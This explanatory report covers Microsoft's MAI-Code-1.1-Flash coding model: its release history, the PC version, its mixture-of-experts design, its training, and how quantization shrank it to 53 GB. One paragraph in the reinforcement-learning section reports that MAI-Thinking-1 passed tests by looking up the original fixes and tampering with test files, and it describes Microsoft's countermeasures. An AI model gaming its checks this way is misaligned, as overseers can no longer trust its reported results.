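# Microsoft's on-device coding model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash

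## What Microsoft announced on October 7, 2026

On October 7, 2026, Microsoft released a compressed version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash that developers can download and run on a PC. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is a small AI model that writes and edits code. Microsoft built it for GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant of its subsidiary GitHub, and has offered it there as a cloud service since August 11, 2026.

Microsoft's October release repackaged an existing model, and the company presented it that way. It announced the release in four bullet points placed above the August post that introduced the cloud model, Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026), without giving the news a separate page. The day's press page, Microsoft's *Windows and Surface October 2026 news* (2026), lists that post among five news items, still under its August headline.

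This makes the post easy to misread. The headline describes a better and faster model "at a quarter of the cost", and the older text includes a 22% gain on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Both claims compare the August cloud model with the one Microsoft launched in June, and neither is about the version for PCs.

The sizes are also consistent with both documents describing the same model. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026) gives a total of 138 billion weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 276 GB. *Advancing the Quality-Efficiency Frontier for Coding AI on Windows PCs* (Vijayan et al., 2026) reports shrinking the model from exactly that size to 53 GB.

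### The releases in order

Microsoft released the first model in the family, MAI-Code-1-Flash, on June 2, 2026, around the time of its Build developer conference. GitHub first offered the model to a limited set of individual Copilot users in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, and planned to widen access over the following weeks (GitHub, 2026).

Version 1.1 followed ten weeks later, on August 11. It accepted images as well as text, and GitHub (2026) set its list price 73% below that of the June model. Subscribers on paid plans could choose it by name, while people on the free and student plans got it only when Copilot's automatic selection picked it. For business customers, GitHub left the model off until an administrator enabled it. On the same day, GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) announced that the June model would leave Copilot on September 10 and suggested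 version 1.1 as the replacement.

The PC version came on October 7. On November 4, Vijayan and colleagues published an engineering account that explains how Microsoft compressed the model and reports its speed on one kind of PC.

On November 17, GitHub (2026) added MAI Code 2 to Copilot for harder work, such as changes across many files, and MAI Code 2 Flash for everyday edits. It also announced that it would retire MAI-Code-1.1-Flash across all Copilot products on December 18, a little over ten weeks after the PC release. GitHub's news entry on the retirement, *Secret scanning on demand for developers and agents*, does not mention the downloadable version. KBY Technologies' guide for administrators, *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements*, gives the same date and also treats the model as another cloud option to replace.

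### The event in San Francisco

Microsoft made the October announcement at a Windows and Surface event, held at Dogpatch Studios in San Francisco and streamed online. The coding model was a small part of the event. *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI* (Herrera, 2026) reported that chief executive Satya Nadella presented a redesign of Windows around AI and a new high-end laptop, the Surface Laptop Ultra. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Nadella on stage, since the laptop runs on Nvidia's new RTX Spark chip.

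Nadella called the redesign "hybrid intelligence", meaning that Windows will use AI running both in the cloud and on the PC. Microsoft wrote on its Windows blog, in a post that a user forum republished as *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, that agents would run locally "when it makes sense" and use the cloud when they need to. Jacob Andreou, the head of Copilot, gave the example of a user asking Copilot to collect the files for a tax return from all over a laptop without any of the work going to the cloud, which he said would be cheaper and faster.

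Andreou was talking about the general Copilot assistant in Windows, which is a separate product from GitHub Copilot. *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft expected the general assistant's hybrid features "in the coming months". For GitHub Copilot, which uses MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, Microsoft promised a first experimental version within October.

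Microsoft intended other models for these machines too. Millward lists DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash differed in that Microsoft had made both the model and the coding assistant around it.

### A coding task from request to finished edit

A small job shows what it means to move such a model onto a PC. Suppose a developer has a program that prints sales reports and asks Copilot to remove the unused imports from report.py and check that the tests still pass. An import is a line that loads other code into a file, and unused ones pile up as a program changes.

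Before passing this sentence to the model, Copilot builds a longer text around it, with standing instructions, some facts about the project and a list of available tools, such as those for opening a file or running a command. The software that does this is called the *harness*. *MAI-Code-1-Flash* (Xu, 2026) describes the harness in Visual Studio Code as connecting the model, the tools and the editor.

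The text enters the model as *tokens*. A token is a word or a piece of a word or of code. For example, "import" might be one token, and a long function name might be four. Cloud providers bill by the token. According to Microsoft's model card, the cloud model used an average of about 8,600 tokens for each task it completed in SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software.

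To produce an answer, the computer runs a long series of multiplications and additions on these tokens, using the model's *weights*, to get one new token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Training set the weights, and using the model does not change them, so the computer uses the same file of numbers for a sales report and a video game.

In this job, the model first outputs a request to open report.py. A model can only produce text, so the harness has to open the file, add its contents to the text and run the model again. The file imports four libraries but uses three. The model next outputs an edit that deletes the line importing the fourth, json, and the harness makes that change on the disk. The model then outputs a command to run the tests.

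One test fails because a second file, export.py, had been importing json through report.py, and the deletion broke it. The harness adds the error message to the text, and the model responds with another edit, which imports json directly in export.py. The tests run again and pass. The model writes a two-sentence summary and stops. The developer then reviews the two changed lines and decides whether to keep them.

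A model that works in a loop like this one is a *coding agent*. The loop is the main difference between it and a chatbot that prints code for a person to paste. Without a harness to run the test that failed and return the error, the first edit would have looked finished. Nadella said at the event that a model alone "doesn't do much for anything" and needs memory, context and a harness layer around it, according to Millward (2026) in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*.

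By the end of the job, the text has grown to include the instructions, the request, two files, two test reports and every step in between. The model has no other record of the task, so it cannot use anything the harness leaves out. A model's *context window* is the most text it can take into account at once, which for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is 256K tokens. A two-line fix uses very little of that, but longer jobs can reach the limit. In January, GitHub (2026) updated Copilot's command-line tool to compress the session's history automatically at about 95% of the limit.

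Microsoft demonstrated the PC version on a larger task similar to the sales-report job. In a recording that Vijayan and colleagues published, a user asks Copilot to search a whole codebase for unused code, imports, dependencies and obsolete feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off). The agent investigates its findings across the project and produces a cleanup plan. The recording shows that the local model can run Copilot's loop over many files, but it ends with the plan, so it doesn't show whether the edits would have worked.

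### What changes when the model is local

A *local model* runs on the user's own machine. Most steps of the sales-report job would stay the same with one. A developer who works in an editor on a PC usually has the project's files there already, and the harness opens them and runs the tests on that PC whichever model is in use. The difference is that the PC, instead of a remote server, would calculate each new token.

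With the cloud model, the harness sends the accumulated text to a data center every time it needs the next step. Machines there hold the weights in memory, do the calculation and return the tokens, and the provider charges for them. With the local model, the PC holds the weights in its memory and does the calculation on its own chip. A developer can let an agent try five approaches to a bug and discard four without paying a provider for the tokens. Vijayan and colleagues advertise this as freedom to experiment.

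Running the model locally shifts the work to the developer's PC. The PC needs enough memory for the weights and for working data that grows with the length of the text, and it shares that memory with the editor, the browser and other open programs. Its chip also determines how fast the model runs, whereas a cloud service can use far larger machines.

Even with a local model, Copilot still relies on the cloud for some tasks. *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot* (Nikoletich and Schaefer, 2026), published on the day of the event, describes a design in which Copilot itself selects which tasks to run on the PC and which to send to a larger model in the cloud. A developer with a suitable PC would therefore often use both.

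### What Microsoft said about the PC version

Microsoft AI's October 7 update is short. These are its main points:

- The PC version uses 3-bit quantization, which means storing the weights at roughly 3 bits each instead of 16.
- It keeps the full context window of 256K tokens.
- Microsoft makes no charge for inference, the running of the model, when a call goes to the local version.
- For best performance Microsoft recommends a device with more than 120 GB of RAM.
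- Experimental access would arrive by the end of October in the GitHub Copilot app, Copilot's command-line tool and Visual Studio Code.

Microsoft also said the compressed model's coding performance was "comparable" to the full-precision model's on two benchmarks, SWE-Bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of tasks carried out through typed commands. The update has no scores for the compressed model, so it does not show how close the two models' results were.

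Microsoft recommends 120 GB of memory for best performance, though it did not present this as a minimum. This recommendation narrows the audience more than anything else on the list, because most laptops have a fraction of that amount. The Surface Laptop Ultra, which Microsoft was launching the same day, meets it with 128 GB, according to Millward, but nearly every PC that developers already owned falls short.

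The promise of free local calls covers only the work that Copilot gives to the PC. Microsoft described the local model as an option for "eligible" coding work and as a complement to cloud models for tasks that need more capability. Those cloud models still cost money to use.

On October 7 the model was available to download, but Microsoft was still only planning to connect it to Copilot, so anyone who ran it on a PC that day had to supply another harness. This matters more than it would for many models because Microsoft trained this family inside Copilot's own production harness. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) explained in June that the purpose was for the model to learn to work with the tools around it.

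## How the model is built and trained

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is a *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It has 138 billion weights but uses only about 5 billion of them to process each token. This is because its *mixture-of-experts* design splits much of the network into many small parts and runs only a few at a time.

### How a mixture of experts processes a token

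A transformer first converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it in two steps. The *attention* step mixes in information from earlier tokens. In the sales-report program, for example, attention can connect the word "json" deep in a file with the line at the top that imports it. The *feed-forward* step then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

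A *dense* transformer uses all of its feed-forward weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts layer instead has many smaller feed-forward networks, called *experts*, and a small *gating network* that selects a few of them for each token. The usual reference for this design is *Outrageously large neural networks* (Shazeer et al., 2017).

When a token's vector $x$ reaches such a layer, four things happen:

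1. The gating network multiplies $x$ by its own weights to get a score $s_i$ for each expert.
2. It keeps the few highest scores and drops the rest.
3. It converts the remaining scores into shares $g_i$ that add up to 1.
4. The selected experts process $x$, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the shares.

If $T$ is the set of selected experts and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, the output of the layer is

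$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i \, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}$$

For example, a small layer might have four experts and select two for each token. Say a token's vector is (1, 2) and the gating weights for the four experts are (2, −1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 1). Multiplying and adding gives the scores 0, 3, −1 and 2, so the layer selects experts 2 and 4. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^2$ about 7.4, their shares are 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 2 outputs (2, 1) and expert 4 outputs (0, 4), the layer's output is 0.73 × (2, 1) + 0.27 × (0, 4), or about (1.46, 1.81). The computer doesn't run experts 1 and 3 for this token, but it might need both for the next one.

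Training sets the gating weights along with all the others, so nobody assigns one expert to Python and another to error messages. The resulting division of work among experts may not match any human category.

### Why 138 billion weights need only 5 billion per token

Each active weight costs roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. With 5 billion active weights, that makes about 10 billion operations. A dense model with 138 billion weights would need about 276 billion, almost 28 times as many. (Attention adds some work on top, which grows with the length of the text.)

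The computer has to keep all the experts in memory, because the gating network can select any of them for the next token. A PC might need less memory if the model used only a few experts for most tokens, but developers train models to spread the work more evenly. For the larger model behind this one, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a training penalty that discourages uneven use of the experts. Vijayan and colleagues point out that the active weights also affect speed, since the computer has to read them from memory for every token.

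People, including Microsoft, sometimes call models in this family "5 billion parameter" models. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), the card for a security model built from MAI-Code-1-Flash, describes it as "a 5B parameter model" but lists 137 billion total parameters and 5 billion active ones. The smaller number is a fair guide to the computation per token, but it greatly understates the model's size. A model with 5 billion weights would take up 10 GB at 16 bits, and this one takes up 276 GB.

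Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026) lists 137 billion total parameters for the June model but no active count. The extra billion parameters in version 1.1 may be in the part that handles images, which the June model lacked. Microsoft has not explained the difference, and both totals are rounded.

### Layers and experts

Microsoft's model card for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash confirms that it uses a mixture-of-experts design but doesn't give the number of layers or experts. The closest guide is MAI-Thinking-1, the reasoning model Microsoft developed it from. Microsoft AI published the structure of MAI-Base-1, the base model for MAI-Thinking-1, and of smaller test models with the same design.

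| Model | Layers | Experts used per token | Active weights | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36-layer test model | 36 | 8 of 512 | 4.0 billion | 100 billion |
| 42-layer test model | 42 | 8 of 512 | 6.1 billion | 159 billion |
| MAI-Base-1 | 78 | 8 of 512 | 34.7 billion | 962 billion |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | not on its card | not on its card | 5 billion | 138 billion |

The coding model uses about 3.6% of its weights per token, the same share as MAI-Base-1, so it could well have 512 experts too. Its number of layers is harder to guess, because its size falls between those of the 36-layer and 42-layer models and the standard design adds layers six at a time.

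In MAI-Base-1, mixture-of-experts layers alternate with layers that have small dense networks. Microsoft AI also tried experts in every layer. The results were about as good for the same amount of computation, but training took longer in practice. In each group of six layers, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens in the first five and the whole text in the sixth. This reduces the working memory that a long text needs, which would be useful on a PC if the coding model has the same pattern.

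### The "compressed" starting point

According to Microsoft's card for version 1.1, training of the coding model started from MAI-Thinking-1's "compressed 5B-active-parameter mid-training checkpoint" rather than from random weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at some point in training.

The card doesn't explain "compressed", but the step must have reduced the number of weights, since MAI-Base-1 has 962 billion and the coding model has 138 billion. The compression for PCs in October is a different operation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The June model's card mentions the same starting point without the word "compressed", although that model was already about as small.

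There is some evidence that Microsoft used *distillation*, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026) lists "Mid-training RKLD synthetic data" among its sources. It does not define RKLD, but in machine learning the abbreviation usually stands for reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one model's predictions are from another's, which researchers use in distillation. Microsoft also reports there that it trained the coding model directly on outputs from internal checkpoints of MAI-Thinking-1. The coding model therefore probably learned from MAI-Thinking-1 at some stage, but this doesn't establish how Microsoft made the first small checkpoint.

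The technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 also uses "compressed" for something else. MAI-Base-1 shortens each token's vector from 6,656 numbers to 3,072 before sending it to the experts, then restores the full length. This reduces traffic between chips during training. The step is a permanent part of the network and is unrelated to making a small model out of a large one.

### Pre-training and mid-training

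Most of what the model has learned about code comes from *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Base-1 on 30 trillion tokens, using 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Code made up 55% of the tokens, science and mathematics about 21%, and general web text 15%. Training covered the available code a little more than twice on average, but only about half of the web text.

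*Mid-training* continued in the same way, with better data and longer documents. It added 3.55 trillion tokens and extended the context window from 16K tokens to 64K and then to 256K, which is MAI-Code-1.1-Flash's current limit.

These figures describe the large model. Microsoft states that the coding model inherited the large model's training data, and gives the total only as more than 10 trillion tokens, the top category on the form.

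### Supervised fine-tuning and synthetic tasks

After mid-training, a model can continue a piece of code but does not reliably follow instructions. Microsoft therefore began with a light round of *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce good example responses. The examples covered instructions and agent tasks, and they taught the model to answer in the format that the software around it, called a harness, needs to carry out requests such as opening a file.

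In the next phase, which Microsoft calls "mid2", the model trained on about 2 million synthetic (AI-generated) agent tasks in two stages, from simpler to more complex. According to its data summary, Microsoft used synthetic tasks because good human examples of software work are scarce and the training needed many tasks with answers that a computer could check. The categories include questions about single files and whole codebases, tasks based on past changes to a project, and work on user interfaces.

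One category is called "SWE Bench (Train/Hard)". It belongs to the same family of benchmarks as SWE-Bench Verified, on which Microsoft reports the model's results. The model therefore practiced on the type of task that the benchmark contains. This is not evidence that it saw the answers, since Microsoft says that it removed held-out test material from the training data.

### Reinforcement learning on real codebases

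The last stage was *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Microsoft used more than 150,000 *environments*, each consisting of a task and the files, tools and tests needed to attempt it and automatically grade the result.

Microsoft AI says it built such environments for MAI-Thinking-1 from the history of public projects on GitHub. Suppose the sales-report program once crashed on months without sales, and a developer fixed the crash and added a test for it. The environment contains the program as it was before the fix and a description of the bug. The model can read files, run commands and edit the code, but it doesn't see the new test. When it finishes, the grader runs the tests. The new test must pass, and the tests that passed before must still pass.

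Microsoft AI started with 102 million proposed changes, of which only 4.87 million were linked to a described problem and met its other conditions. An AI agent built a working environment for 2.08 million of those. After checks that the tests distinguished a fix from a failure, 265,617 remained, from 94,044 projects. Microsoft's card for the coding model gives only the number of its environments, so it's unclear how many came from this collection.

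To learn from the grades, MAI-Thinking-1 made up to 128 attempts at the same task, and training compared each attempt with the rest of the group. For attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$, the comparison is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If one attempt in a group of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt gets a value of about +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of those in the other three. If all four had passed, the comparison would provide no training signal, which is why Microsoft AI used only tasks with a pass rate between 10% and 80%.

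MAI-Thinking-1 found ways to pass tests without working out the fix itself. It searched for the original fix on the internet and in the project's saved history, and it tampered with tests. Microsoft AI restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading. Because some methods of tampering were hard to block, it also used a language model to check for other tricks.

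It is unclear how much of this stage was new for version 1.1. Its model card repeats the June model's figures of 2 million tasks and 150,000 environments, while Microsoft AI's August announcement gives "hundreds of thousands" of environments. Microsoft also lists the June model as a dependency of version 1.1, without explaining what the newer model took from it. The stated training period, however, grew from March–May to March–August 2026.

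### Training inside Copilot's harness

MAI-Thinking-1 trained on software tasks with two general tools, one that runs commands and one that replaces an exact piece of text in a file. A model that has learned to edit files one way can waste steps or fail when a harness requires another. Microsoft trained the coding model in Copilot's own harness, so it practiced the same actions it performs for users.

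While training the June model, Microsoft AI also used the harness to test intermediate checkpoints on bug fixes, questions about codebases, refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and tasks adapted from real Copilot use. A checkpoint that did better in these tests was therefore more likely to do better in the product.

The model's skills carry over to other software with more training. Microsoft's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* describes how the company continued the June model's reinforcement learning in Excel, where it learned to use spreadsheet tools. Microsoft now runs the resulting model in Excel. The decision to retrain it for a new product suggests that developers who run the PC version in another harness may not get its full ability.

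### Adaptive solution length

Microsoft also trained the model to use fewer tokens on easy tasks and more on hard ones, which the company calls adaptive solution length control. Deleting an unused import should take a few hundred tokens, while tracing a bug through ten files may take many thousands. On a PC, using fewer tokens saves time more than money, because the developer has to wait for each one.

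Microsoft's card does not give the method. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI subtracted a penalty from the reward that depended on both length and difficulty:

$$\text{penalty} = 0.25 \times \text{pass rate} \times \frac{\text{length of the attempt}}{\text{maximum length}}$$

An attempt that uses a quarter of the maximum length gets a penalty of 0.05 on an easy task that the model solves 80% of the time, and about 0.006 on a hard one that it solves 10% of the time. Because the penalty is eight times as large on the easy task, the model learns to give shorter answers on tasks it usually solves. The coding model may well use a similar rule, given its origins.

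### Image input

Version 1.1 accepts images but produces only text, so it can turn a screenshot of a web page into code for a similar page, not into a new image. Microsoft trained it on fewer than a million images, mainly screenshots and user interface layouts, with some general pictures. That is a small collection compared with the 10 trillion tokens of text, and Microsoft chose it for programming work. Nothing in the collection suggests that the model would be good at tasks like reading medical scans.

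### What Microsoft discloses about the data

The public sources Microsoft names are GitHub's public projects, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Microsoft also used pages that Bingbot, its search engine's crawler, collected between February 2024 and December 2025. It says it excluded pages behind paywalls and sites that had opted out of AI training.

Microsoft also used prompts from Copilot users on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans who had not opted out, after removing identifying information. The model wrote its own responses to these prompts during reinforcement learning, and the prompts also helped train a separate model that scores answers. Xu says Microsoft does not train on data from Copilot's Business and Enterprise customers.

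A coding model's training data goes out of date as programming libraries change. Microsoft's model card says the pre-training data ends in December 2025. For MAI-Thinking-1, however, Microsoft AI gives a separate date for each kind of source, and the public GitHub code ends in June 2025. Later training used datasets collected as late as July 2026, which may cover some of the changes since then. The model may still write outdated code for libraries that changed in late 2025, so its output for them is worth checking against the current documentation.

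Microsoft says it trained the June model "without distillation from third-party models", meaning that it did not teach the model to copy another company's model, such as one of OpenAI's. This matters to businesses that worry about where a model's abilities came from. However, Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) shows that it used other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, to prepare the data by labelling and filtering material and writing descriptions of public code.

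Labeling and filtering are not distillation in the usual sense, because the model is never trained to reproduce the other model's text. The descriptions of code come closer to distillation. If they were used as training text, the June model learned partly from sentences written by GPT-4o or GPT-5, but it is unclear from the summary whether they were. Microsoft is more precise about version 1.1, stating that it used no publicly available general-purpose model to create synthetic outputs for direct training.

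Microsoft's disclosures do not include enough detail for an outsider to check such statements. The company confirms that the data include copyrighted material but keeps the names of its commercial suppliers confidential. It describes the websites it used most only by type, such as news outlets and developer forums. It also does not break down the coding model's data by source, so the nearest available substitute is the set of proportions published for MAI-Thinking-1.

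## How 276 GB of weights became 53 GB

The PC version is quantized, which means it keeps all 138 billion of the model's weights but stores each one less precisely. The weights take up 53 GB, instead of 276 GB at 16 bits each. Since a byte has eight bits, that is 53 × 8 ÷ 138, or about 3.07 bits per weight. The 53 GB and 138 billion figures are rounded, so the true average could be between about 3.03 and 3.11 bits.

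Microsoft AI described the result as "3-bit quantization" in October. In November, Vijayan and colleagues at Microsoft called it a "mixed-precision checkpoint", meaning a file in which some weights get more bits than others. Both descriptions can be right if weights typically get 3 bits but some get more or fewer. The average of 3.07 bits per weight is consistent with this, but it doesn't show which weights got more.

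### Rounding weights to a 3-bit grid

Three bits can distinguish eight values, such as the whole numbers from −4 to 3. To quantize a group of weights, a program divides each weight $w$ by a shared number, the *scale* $s$, and rounds the result to one of those eight whole numbers. When the model runs, the computer multiplies by the scale again to get an approximate weight $\hat{w}$:

$$q = \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = s \, q$$

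Of the four weights 0.42, −0.13, 0.07 and −0.70, the largest in magnitude is −0.70. Mapping it to −4, the end of the grid, gives a scale of 0.70 ÷ 4 = 0.175.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.175 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.40 | 2 | 0.350 | −0.070 |
| −0.13 | −0.74 | −1 | −0.175 | −0.045 |
| 0.07 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.000 | −0.070 |
| −0.70 | −4.00 | −4 | −0.700 | 0.000 |

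The largest weight keeps its exact value and the smallest is rounded to zero, because the largest weight sets the grid spacing for the whole group. If the last weight were −1.40, the scale would double to 0.35, and both −0.13 and 0.07 would be rounded to zero.

Several methods reduce this problem by mixing the weights before rounding, which spreads each extreme value over many positions. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) mixes a coding agent's weights with a mathematical rotation before rounding them to 2 to 3 bits each. The software compensates for the rotation when the model runs.

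### Counting the scales

The scales take up space too. In the example, four 3-bit numbers and one 16-bit scale make 28 bits, or 7 bits per weight, more than twice the 3 bits used for the number alone. Practical formats therefore share each scale among more weights. *AlphaQ* (2026), a method for mixture-of-experts models, uses groups of 128. A 16-bit scale adds 16 ÷ 128 = 0.125 bits per weight, for a total of 3.125.

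Smaller groups let the grid follow the weights more closely, but they take more space because there are more scales to store. *DuoRate* (2026) compares common 4-bit formats, including MXFP4 and Nvidia's NVFP4. MXFP4 has an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, which adds 0.25 bits per weight, and NVFP4 has one for every 16, which adds 0.5.

A plain 3-bit file with a 16-bit scale for each 128 weights uses 3.125 bits per weight, so 138 billion weights would fill 53.9 GB, almost a gigabyte more than Microsoft reports. Extra bits for some layers would make the file larger still. Judging from the file size, the PC version probably uses a different format, and Microsoft must have saved space by sharing each scale among more weights, using fewer bits for each scale, or giving some weights fewer than 3 bits.

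Names like "3-bit" can be misleading because publishers count bits differently. Kim counts everything in the text model, including the scales and the layers that convert tokens to and from vectors. By that count, a file published as "3.00 bits per weight" in EXL3, a format for running models at home, uses 3.77. The 3.07 figure for Microsoft's model also includes everything, so "3-bit" is a fair name for it.

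### Why some weights get more bits

Adding one bit doubles the number of grid points and roughly halves the rounding errors, so the squared error falls to about a quarter. The same reduction matters much more in some parts of a model than in others.

Suppose two equal-sized parts of the model must average 3 bits per weight. If both use 3 bits, rounding the first adds 8 units of error to the model's predictions and rounding the second adds 1, for a total of 9. If the first uses 4 bits and the second uses 2, the errors become 2 and 4, so the total falls to 6 while the file stays the same size.

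A real model has hundreds of such parts or more, and a program searches for the best division. The compressed files published as *Qwen3.8-27B · GSQ-RCO GGUFs* come from a search of this kind, which chose a format for every block of weights according to its sensitivity, within a fixed total size. Kim treats the choice as a knapsack problem, the classic puzzle of packing the most value into a limited space:

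$$\min_{k_1, k_2, \ldots} \; \sum_m \ell_m(k_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_m n_m k_m \le \text{budget}$$

Here $k_m$ is the number of bits per weight in part $m$, $n_m$ is the number of weights in that part, and $\ell_m$ is the estimated harm from rounding them to $k_m$ bits. The estimates can fail at the extremes. When Kim's program assigned 1 bit per weight to 12 parts, raising them to 2 bits helped far more than estimated, so Kim set a minimum of 2 bits for those parts.

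In a mixture-of-experts model, the parts that process every token, such as attention and the gating networks, are the obvious candidates for extra bits. An error in these parts affects every token, and a gating error can send a token to the wrong expert. Extra bits here also add little to the model's size because, as *Q-Strata* (2026) points out, these parts hold only a small fraction of the weights. *Q-Strata* keeps them at a fixed precision and varies the bits among the experts. AlphaQ stores them at 4 bits and gives the experts between 1 and 4.

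The size of these shared parts in MAI-Code-1.1-Flash can only be estimated. If the model selects 8 of 512 experts per layer, as MAI-Base-1 does, its totals of 138 billion weights and 5 billion active weights imply about 2.9 billion shared weights and 135.1 billion expert weights. The table shows how much space the shared weights would leave for the experts in a 53 GB file.

| Precision of the shared weights | Size of the shared weights | Left for the experts | Average bits per expert weight |
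|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5.8 GB | 47.2 GB | 2.80 |
| 8 bits | 2.9 GB | 50.1 GB | 2.97 |
| 4 bits | 1.5 GB | 51.5 GB | 3.05 |

The last column includes the scales. If Microsoft kept the shared weights at 8 or 16 bits, some of the experts' weights would have to be below 3 bits. Even if it kept them at 4 bits, 3-bit experts would leave little room for the scales. So it probably stored some weights at more than 3 bits and others at fewer.

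There is good evidence that mixing bit widths across experts helps when the average number of bits is low. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports tests on Mixtral 8x7B, an older mixture-of-experts model, using eight sets of mostly short questions. At full precision, the model took up 96.8 GB and scored 72.7% on average. With 3 bits for every expert, it took up 19.3 GB and scored 70.9%. With 2 bits for every expert, it took up 13.1 GB and scored 58.7%. A mixture that also averaged 2 bits took up the same space and scored 62.6%.

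DuoRate went further with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which has 6,144 experts in total. It matched 4-bit formats with 2.9 bits per weight by choosing each expert's precision separately. It left everything except the experts at 16 bits, as in the first row of the table above.

### What calibration does

Rounding every weight to the nearest grid point is often not the best choice, because the model depends on the sums its layers compute rather than on single weights. If the inputs to the four weights in the example are all 1, the original weights give 0.42 − 0.13 + 0.07 − 0.70 = −0.34. The restored weights give −0.525, because the errors all go in the same direction. Rounding the third weight up to 0.175 instead of down to 0 increases its own error from 0.07 to 0.105, but the sum becomes −0.35, only 0.01 away from the original.

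This trick works only if the four inputs usually rise and fall together. To check, developers run the original model on sample text and record what reaches each layer, a step called *calibration*. GPTQ, a widely used method, uses these records to round weights so that later choices make up for earlier errors. They can also show which parts of the model most need extra bits.

The results depend on the sample. Kim notes that many methods use short pieces of web text, which look nothing like a coding agent's session, with its long files and test reports. Kim instead recorded sessions in which the full model worked on open-source software, and measured how far the compressed model's predictions moved from the full model's:

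$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{t \in M} \text{KL}\left(p_{\text{full}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{compressed}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $x_{<t}$ is all the text before token $t$. The set $M$ contains only the tokens the model wrote. In the sales-report job, $M$ would include the edit that deletes the import but not the contents of report.py. Both models still receive the file as input, but the compressed one isn't scored on predicting text it will never have to write.

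A sample can also be too narrow. Kim adjusted the scales of an early 2-bit version using only coding sessions, and that version scored 77.3% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 97.7% for the full model. Adding general questions and documents to the sample raised the score to 86.0%.

Vijayan and colleagues also write that a low-bit model needs calibration, along with mixed precision, to preserve quality. Microsoft probably had plenty of suitable calibration data, because it trained the model on many tasks in Copilot's harness.

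### Experts that the sample rarely reaches

Calibration is harder for a mixture of experts because each expert processes only the tokens that the gating network sends it. *EAQuant* (2025) starts from a typical sample of 128 passages with 4,096 tokens each, or about 524,000 tokens. If a layer selects 8 of 512 experts for each token, each expert will receive about 8,200 tokens on average. *MoEQuant* (2025) found that a single set of sample texts usually leaves many experts with far fewer tokens than the average.

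With too few tokens, calibration can make bad choices look good. Suppose the only token in the sample to reach the four example weights has the inputs (1, 1, 1, 1). Rounding the third weight up then seems to cause almost no error. A second token with inputs (0, 0, 1, 0) would have revealed the larger error.

An expert with $d$ inputs needs at least $d$ tokens to rule out blind spots of this kind. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) explains that with fewer tokens, the matrix that records how the inputs vary together is singular, so it contains no information about some combinations of inputs. The experts in MAI-Base-1 take 3,072 inputs. If the coding model's experts were the same size, any expert that received less than about three-eighths of the average number of tokens in the EAQuant sample would have too few.

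A medical model had this problem at 4 bits. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports that rarely used experts get larger rounding errors, which can make the loss of accuracy unpredictable. To address this, the developers had the full model answer questions from many fields, which activated nearly all the experts, and calibrated on those answers.

Other methods select or add text to fill the gaps. *RTAQ* (2026) starts with 1,024 documents, counts how often each one activates each expert, and keeps the 128 that together give the best coverage. Without such a step, the program that allocates bits would have no estimate of how much lower precision harms an expert that no token reaches. EAQuant keeps adding text until the neglected experts have received enough tokens.

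If a coding model's rarely used experts are poorly calibrated, only unusual work might suffer, such as code in a less common programming language. SWE-Bench Verified could easily miss this because all of its tasks are in Python.

### Is the compressed model really "comparable"?

The full model scored 72.6% on SWE-Bench Verified and 62.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Microsoft's model card. Microsoft AI says the compressed model is "comparable" on both but gives no scores for it. Tests of other models at about 3 bits per weight offer some idea of how likely this claim is to be true.

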